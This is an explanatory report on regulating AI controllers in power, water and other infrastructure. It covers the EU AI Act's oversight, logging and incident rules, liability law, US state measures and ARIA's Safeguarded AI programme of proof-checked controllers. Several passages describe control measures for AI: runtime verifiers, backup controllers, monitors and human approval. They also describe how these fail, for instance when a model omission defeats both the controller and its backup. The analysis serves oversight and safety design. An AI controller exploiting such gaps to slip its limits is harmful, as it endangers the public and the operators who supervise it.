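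A deployer must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. A bank can usually process loan applications by hand for a week, but a water company can suspend its controller only if its staff still know how to run the pumps by hand.

### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for infrastructure. A provider could record every command a controller sends to a valve but not the sensor readings behind it. Investigators would then struggle to tell whether the controller or a sensor was at fault. Uber's records, by contrast, were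 detailed enough for the NTSB to reconstruct the Tempe crash.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws specify a different period. That is a short time for investigating a major accident. The Spanish regulator opened its first cases almost a year after the blackout, and by then a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted those from the blackout.

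Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", in the definition quoted by the European Commission (2025). According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other incidents. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the evidence.

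The Act does not define "irreversible". Engineers restored power in Spain within 16 hours, so a lawyer could argue that even a national blackout was serious but reversible. If someone died because of the blackout, the provider would have to report the death but could take up to ten days.

A second problem is that the two-day deadline may seldom apply to infrastructure. Where another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission's example of such a law is NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services. This limit saves companies from reporting the same event twice. But NIS2 mainly covers the security of networks and information systems, and it is less clear how well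 it covers bad decisions by an AI controller that nobody has attacked.

The draft guidance is stricter about causes because it includes indirect harm, such as an injury to a patient after a doctor acts on an incorrect medical analysis. By the same reasoning, a provider could not avoid reporting a bad recommendation just because an operator had approved it.

Article 73's omission of near misses is more serious. If a controller sends a dangerous command and the protection system stops it, nobody suffers harm, so Article 73 requires no report. The North American standard for automatic grid schemes requires owners to analyse harmless operations too.

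### Where infrastructure gets lighter treatment

The Act makes several exceptions for infrastructure.

| Question | AI in infrastructure | Other high-risk uses on the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the system before use? | The provider | Usually the provider, but an outside body for some biometric systems |
| Must a deployer assess the effects on fundamental rights? | No | Yes, for public bodies, companies providing public services, and some banks and insurers |
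| Can people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them? | No | Generally yes |
| Where does the provider register the system? | In a national register | In an EU database, most of which is public |

Self-assessment under Article 43 is therefore the normal rule, not a special exception for infrastructure. The Act's preamble justifies it by citing outside certifiers' limited experience with AI of this kind, and presents it as suitable for an initial phase. This is a fair point, since an inspector who doesn't understand a learned controller adds cost without adding much safety. But although Boeing also assessed much of its own work, the FAA still had to certify its aircraft before they could carry passengers. The Act doesn't require any public authority to approve an AI system for a water network before it is used, although national authorities can investigate it later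 and fine companies.

The other exceptions concern Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments, and Article 86, on explanations. They probably exist because infrastructure AI seldom makes decisions about particular people, and an explanation of a pressure sensor's output, for example, would mean little to most residents.

That reasoning is weaker for systems that share out a limited service. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a traffic control system that gives some road users priority over others. A similar system on a power grid might select which districts to disconnect during a shortage. If it repeatedly selected the same poor district because that caused the smallest financial loss, residents would have good reason to ask why. The Act requires neither individual explanations nor an assessment before deployment for these systems, although an assessment would suit this problem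 better because the unfairness comes from the pattern of disconnections.

The Omnibus also leaves AI in infrastructure to national authorities. The EU's AI Office gained sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models, but not for those used in infrastructure, where specialist regulators already exist. These regulators know the equipment, but the 27 member states could interpret words like "effective" differently.

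### The delay to December 2027

The infrastructure rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed the rules by 16 months. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

Standards are important because the Act's requirements are general. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, it has to guess what an inspector will accept as effective oversight. Voluntary international documents already address some of these issues. Sharma and Pursiainen cite one from 2024 on placing conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and another on observing AI systems and transferring control to people. But following these documents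 does not give a company the same legal protection.

The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on incident reports, but the Commission announced only a draft, on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The guidelines on which systems are high-risk were open for comment until 23 June 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss still described them as a draft after the Omnibus appeared in late July, as did the Commission's help page in September.

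The duty to report serious incidents starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which infrastructure systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect on infrastructure before then.

The delay is easier to defend than the exemption that comes with it. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private companies have no deadline. The exemption covers a whole model, so if a provider lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years.

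It is unclear how this applies to a controller that engineers retrain. The Act's preamble equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification", which largely means a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. A system from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment. Companies could therefore be reluctant to improve an old controller, in case doing so brings it under the full rules.

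### Liability for defective software

Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act, but the Act does not compensate victims. Victims can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless.

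The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive left room for dispute about whether software was a product. Its replacement expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a security update, within the manufacturer's control. This rule suits learned controllers because their behaviour may change with each new version.

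Suppose a learned controller adds too much chlorine to a town's water and a resident falls ill. The resident would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the illness, which could mean hiring experts to examine thousands of trained numbers. The directive helps in three ways:

1. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
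2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes the third rule as shifting the burden of proof to the developer. That is broadly right, but the victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then rebut this with evidence. The second rule makes the AI Act's definitions matter in court. If the chlorine controller is not high-risk, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it, and the resident has one fewer way to obtain a presumption.

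The directive would do little for the victims of most blackouts. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but doesn't compensate businesses for lost production, so a claim like Repsol's for €175 million would have to rely on other law. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. A water company that bought a sound controller and then left it unsupervised would normally be liable under national negligence law or its contracts.

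### Montana, California and New York

American states have tried narrower measures. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly restricts the government's power to limit private use of computing, but it also requires a company to have a reasonable risk management policy when AI wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company may write the policy after putting the system into service, which is too late to inform the decision to use it.

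California's bill SB 833 proposes much closer supervision. According to Htin, it would require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out. Whether this is practical depends on how often the system acts. Google's cooling controller sends new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person could review each one, although Google's operators found this kind of work tiresome. The water tank's controller adjusts its valve every second, or 86,400 times a day. If each review took ten seconds, the tank would need at least ten people on duty at all times, and each correction would arrive about ten seconds late.

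Human approval of each command makes more sense for rare actions with serious consequences, such as reconnecting a district after a blackout. For fast controllers, a person could approve the limits the system must stay within. A law that required approval of every command could lead companies to approve commands without checking them, or to use older controllers that don't count as AI but may be no safer.

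On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to submit an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for managing it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulators were worried about false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and planned to compare the policies with accepted governance frameworks.

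The order's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so it covers the demand forecasts and outage warnings that the EU's draft guidelines leave out. Like the reporting that RAND proposed, the order should give the regulator a chance to notice if several companies depend on the same software, but it does not make any of these systems safer by itself. An inventory also goes out of date quickly, so New York will need to repeat the exercise or require companies to report changes.

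### Does the law require a capable overseer?

Htin mainly criticizes laws like the AI Act and California's bill for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. Besides research on automation bias, Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in Indonesia, in which the crew failed to notice for several minutes that a faulty automatic throttle was producing uneven engine power. If the law requires vigilance that people cannot sustain, it makes them likely to break it and puts the operator in a moral crumple zone.

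This criticism is too harsh as a description of the AI Act's text. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which are all parts of the capacity to oversee, and Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. The criticism is much stronger as a prediction of what inspectors will check. They can easily confirm that a company has named an overseer and kept a training certificate, but neither shows whether that person would notice a fault during a night shift.

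Htin also argues that vague duties make negligence hard to judge. American courts often use a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the solvent tank would overflow once in 100 years without a trip, causing €10 million of damage. The expected loss is €100,000 a year. A trip that costs €5,000 a year and prevents nine overflows in ten saves €90,000, so leaving it out is negligent. The remaining expected loss is €10,000 a year. Paying people €300,000 a year to watch the tank day and night would then be unjustified under the formula, even if they never missed a fault.

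The formula can therefore favour equipment over human oversight, even where a statute insists on a person. Htin identifies a further difficulty. If a company uses AI because it detects patterns that people cannot see, the burden of checking its output by eye becomes practically infinite, and the formula seems to excuse everyone. Htin's solution is to define the burden as a set of steps that a court can verify:

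- The deployer would have to design the operator's job around human abilities and train people for failures as well as normal running.
- The developer would have to show that it followed a recognised safety standard, or a court would presume negligence when the system caused unexplained harm.
- Both would have to monitor the system in service and report failures, including near misses by deployers.

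One of Htin's suggestions is to make people form their own view before they see the software's recommendation. A grid operator might first record whether a line is safe to reconnect, then look again if the recommendation differed. This could reduce automation bias in decisions that allow several minutes, but it would not have helped in the last 27 seconds of the Iberian collapse. The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on general frameworks such as NIST's, because a company can document every recommended process and still have an operator who misses half the faults.

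The broader criticism has good answers. Sharma and Pursiainen, who favor matching the kind of oversight to the task, note that laws set only broad conditions and that technical standards are often more precise. A legislature could hardly choose one response time to suit traffic lights, water mains and power grids. The Act's flexible wording also lets a provider rely on limits on the system's authority where human monitoring would be useless.

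This defence depends on standards that define "effective" oversight in a way an inspector can measure. A standard could require the provider and deployer to test ordinary operators on simulated faults, without warning, and report how many the operators caught in time. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than 1 fault in 10, the rate that HSE assumes in a well-designed system, the operators would need to catch 29 faults in a row. A company could collect those results in a few months of regular simulator training.

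## The Safeguarded AI programme: public deliberation about what a controller must do

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of AI in infrastructure but leaves companies and standards bodies to work out how safe is safe enough. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, proposed that the people affected should help set numerical safety limits before anyone switches a controller on. The controller could run only if a mathematical proof showed that it kept to those limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched the programme in 2024 with £59 million. The programme has since turned mainly to cybersecurity, and none of its controllers appears to be running a power grid or any other live infrastructure.

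### From a model of the grid to a checked proof

The programme's founding document, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the fact that testers cannot try every situation. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee that covers every condition a controller might plausibly meet. In simplified form:

for every condition C in the set I, Pr(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

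Here I is the set of plausible conditions and p is the highest acceptable probability.

In a hypothetical example, a town gets 10 megawatts of its power through a connection that fails about once in ten years. When it fails, a battery has to replace the lost power for six minutes while a standby engine starts. An AI controller charges the battery when electricity is cheap and sells the stored energy when prices are high.

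Engineers first need a mathematical model of the town's grid, including the range of demand, the battery's losses and the failure rates of the connection and the engine. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems help write the model, and people review every change to it, much as programmers review one another's code.

The specification comes next. The town might require that such outages happen no more than once in 1,000 years on average. Dalrymple gives a more general example, in which the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. On a grid, if "doing nothing" means that nobody balances supply and demand, everyone soon loses power anyway, so even a terrible controller would pass. The existing controller is a better baseline. The period also matters, because 1 in 10,000 per day allows one harmful event about every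 27 years, while the same probability per year allows one every 10,000 years.

An AI system then searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification and writes it out as a certificate, which a small, simple program can check. Checking a proof is often far easier than finding one, just as it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find those two factors. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, but they still have to trust the checker, the model and the specification.

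For the town, the proof might show that the battery always holds at least 1 megawatt-hour, enough to supply 10 megawatts for six minutes. If the engine fails to start once in 100 attempts, the town loses power once in 10 × 100 = 1,000 years, which just meets the specification. If residents had demanded no more than one outage in 10,000 years, no valid proof would exist until the town bought a second engine.

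Proving in advance that a large neural network is safe in every condition may be too hard, so Dalrymple's document also describes a method that checks each action just before the controller takes it. A fast verifier has to confirm that a simple backup controller could still make the system safe afterwards. Suppose the battery holds 1.3 megawatt-hours. If the controller proposes to sell 0.2, the battery keeps 1.1 and the sale goes ahead. If it proposes to sell 0.5, only 0.8 would remain, which is too little, so the backup takes over and stops the sale. The backup also takes over if the verifier runs out of time. Since the system starts in a state the backup can handle, and every permitted action leads to another such state, the backup can always keep the system safe, as long as the model is right. The limit on the controller's authority therefore changes with the state of the battery.

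### What people would have to decide

No proof can determine which harms count, how likely each is allowed to be, or whether to deploy the controller. Dalrymple assigned these questions to a "sociotechnical gate", where diverse groups would deliberate on the limits and then use the proven figures to make a go/no-go decision. The town's residents might agree on the risk of power cuts and still refuse the controller because the battery's owner would keep all the profit.

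In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for research on how to run such a process. It invited work on representative deliberation, on bargaining between people whose goals cannot be reconciled, and on "societal risk curves". Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation use these curves to specify how often accidents with at least a given number of deaths may happen. For example, a society might accept an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, but one with 100 or more only once in 100,000 years. That society would be treating the larger accident as more than ten times as bad.

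Six teams won funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page about them:

- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, on AI that follows the law;
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on better formal models of society;
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, on governing organisations that develop advanced AI;
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA research centre in Germany, on verifying safety while preserving privacy;
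- Markus Brill, then at the University of Warwick, on combining people's preferences about safety;
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, on deliberation about AI specifications.

Brill's team has since studied how a society could turn individual views into a list of acceptable options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give three reasons to reject an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. They mention grid companies deciding what an automatic system may do without human approval, but none of their five datasets concerns grids. They built 60 simulated decisions from one dataset, which covers people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys.

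In 37 of the 60 decisions, requiring majority approval let through options that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60, a rule that protected only minorities let through options that most people rejected. A combined rule avoided both faults, but this was mathematically guaranteed, so the simpler rules' failure rates are more informative.

### An invented dispute over power cuts

Suppose a region has 70,000 homes in a city and 30,000 in a town at the end of a long power line. In a shortage, the controller can disconnect the town to keep the rest of the region running. The more readily it does this, the more often the town alone loses power and the less often the whole region loses power. Engineers offer five settings, which would produce these average numbers of power cuts per century.

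| Setting | Town alone | Whole region | Total for a city home | Total for a town home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 41 |

If each home has one vote and people vote for the fewest cuts to their own home, setting 5 wins by 70% to 30%. Setting 5 causes a total of 1.3 million household power cuts a century, compared with 700,000 under setting 3.

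Bargaining starts from what happens if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose the present system would then stay, with 12 cuts a century for a city home and 24 for a town home. A formula by the mathematician John Nash picks the setting with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Setting 3 scores (12 − 4) × (24 − 14) = 80 and setting 2 scores 72, while setting 5 would leave the town worse off than no deal. But if the present system gave town homes only 15 cuts, the formula would pick setting 2. The result depends on how well each side can manage without an agreement, which may have little to do with fairness.

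A fixed safety floor could instead forbid any setting that cuts power to a home more than 25 times a century. That would rule out setting 5 however people vote, and the city's majority would then choose setting 4. Dutch law sets a similar limit for the Maeslant barrier. A floor is easy to understand and enforce, but somebody has to choose the number. If the limit were 20 cuts instead of 25, setting 4 would be forbidden too.

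These methods therefore give three different specifications. Voting allows 40 cuts to the town alone and 1 to the whole region, bargaining allows 10 and 4, and the floor followed by a vote allows 20 and 2. An AI system could prove that a controller meets any one of these specifications, and the checker would accept the proof.

The rules that Dong and colleagues study can also be applied to this case. Suppose city residents, who are 70% of voters, approve of settings 3 to 5, and townspeople, the other 30%, approve of settings 1 to 3. Majority approval leaves settings 3, 4 and 5. Under the basic rule for protecting minorities, a group with 30% of the voters can block an option if none of them approves of it and all of them prefer more than 70% of the options on the list to it. Townspeople can block setting 5 because they prefer four of the five settings (80%) to it, but they can't block setting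 4 because they prefer only three (60%) to it. The combined rule compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the option, here 30 to 70, which lowers the threshold from 70% to about 57%. Townspeople can then block setting 4 as well, leaving only setting 3, which both groups approve of.

### When the grid differs from the model

A proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only if the model includes everything that matters. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, accepts that the guarantee holds only while the real setting is consistent with the model. The article appeared weeks after the Iberian blackout, when experts at Spain's grid company suspected fluctuating renewable output and problems with synchronisation. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help by managing energy storage better and keeping the frequency steady. Investigators later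 traced the collapse to excessive voltage. If engineers had built a model around the early explanation, they could have produced a correct proof about frequency and still had a blackout caused by excessive voltage.

The programme replies that experts would audit the model and that the first applications would be in fields where the science is well understood. The model could use a range of probabilities when nobody knows the exact one. Once the controller was running, a monitor would compare incoming measurements with the model's assumptions and raise an alarm if they diverged.

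Monitoring helps only with what somebody measures, and Spanish grid staff could not see most small solar installations. It also requires time to respond, and the final collapse took less than half a minute. The backup controller is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because its proof relies on the same model. An omission from that model could defeat both controllers, much as a faulty shared sensor can disable both a controller and its protection system.

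The best defence of the approach is that tests and expert judgement also depend on assumptions, and a formal model makes those assumptions explicit so that critics can find them. Such a model would have included Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation of MCAS, with a probability attached. This works only if outsiders can read the model, and security concerns may prevent that, as with the verified software model of the Maeslant barrier.

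### Values that resist numbers

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safe" is often vague in ways that mathematics alone cannot resolve. People have to decide what the word means in a particular place, and this is partly a political choice about who develops the system and how others will use it. Dobbe et al. want developers to give those affected ways to raise problems, and regard deliberation as a goal of AI safety rather than just a step towards it.

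The dispute between the town and the city involves such choices. The table counts a two-minute power cut and a two-day one equally, and ignores whether a cut comes on a mild afternoon or a freezing night. Engineers can add duration and temperature to the specification. Deciding how many short power cuts are as bad as one death is harder, and many residents may have no settled view. If a facilitator insists on a number, they will probably give one, but it will suggest much more certainty than they have.

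The programme planned for groups to deliberate first and revise the specification as they learned more; it does not claim that mathematics can choose people's values. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also wants methods that work when information about people's preferences is incomplete or uncertain. The people who run infrastructure already make such trade-offs, as with the Maeslant barrier's closing level, often without writing them down.

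Precise limits can be useful even when they express an imprecise judgement, so the objection does not rule out the approach. But deliberation has to continue after the controller starts operating, and somebody has to be able to reopen the specification. Otherwise a controller could keep a valid certificate for limits that residents no longer accept.

### Who draws up the options

Few residents could read a mathematical model of their grid, so experts would explain it to them and probably draft the choices. Dalrymple acknowledged a substantial risk that the people affected would have too little say in specifications, and included the work on deliberation to reduce that risk. As a further safeguard, Dong and colleagues require a rule to identify which voters or options are responsible for each rejection.

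That makes the count transparent, but it doesn't stop engineers from changing the result by adding settings to the list. Suppose they add settings 6 and 7, which cut off the town even more often. Townspeople now prefer only four of the seven settings (57%) to setting 5. The basic rule requires 70%, so they can no longer block it, even though nobody has changed their mind. Residents would be better protected if they could propose settings themselves and had money to hire their own engineers.

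### The turn to cybersecurity

The programme originally aimed to demonstrate its method in at least one practical field, and grid balancing was a leading candidate. In April 2025, University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One project, SAGEflex, is about coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid companies have not adopted learned controllers for this because the controllers lack safety guarantees. The project's listed results are a method for coordinating large numbers of devices and a study of data centres that adjust their power use to steady the grid's frequency, and they do not include a trial on a live grid.

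In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI for the programme, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, for which it had planned £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024).

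Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme now focuses on tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. Ammann still describes a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application, and ARIA names grid balancing as a possible demonstration. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for either.

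Research on deliberation continues, but Ammann's plan no longer lists go/no-go decisions among its tasks. There is also less disagreement to study in cybersecurity. Hardly anyone disputes that a firewall should block forged commands to a power station, whereas the town and the city have a conflict over who should lose power. The programme could therefore produce much better tools for proving that a controller meets its specification without finding out whether the public can agree on a specification.
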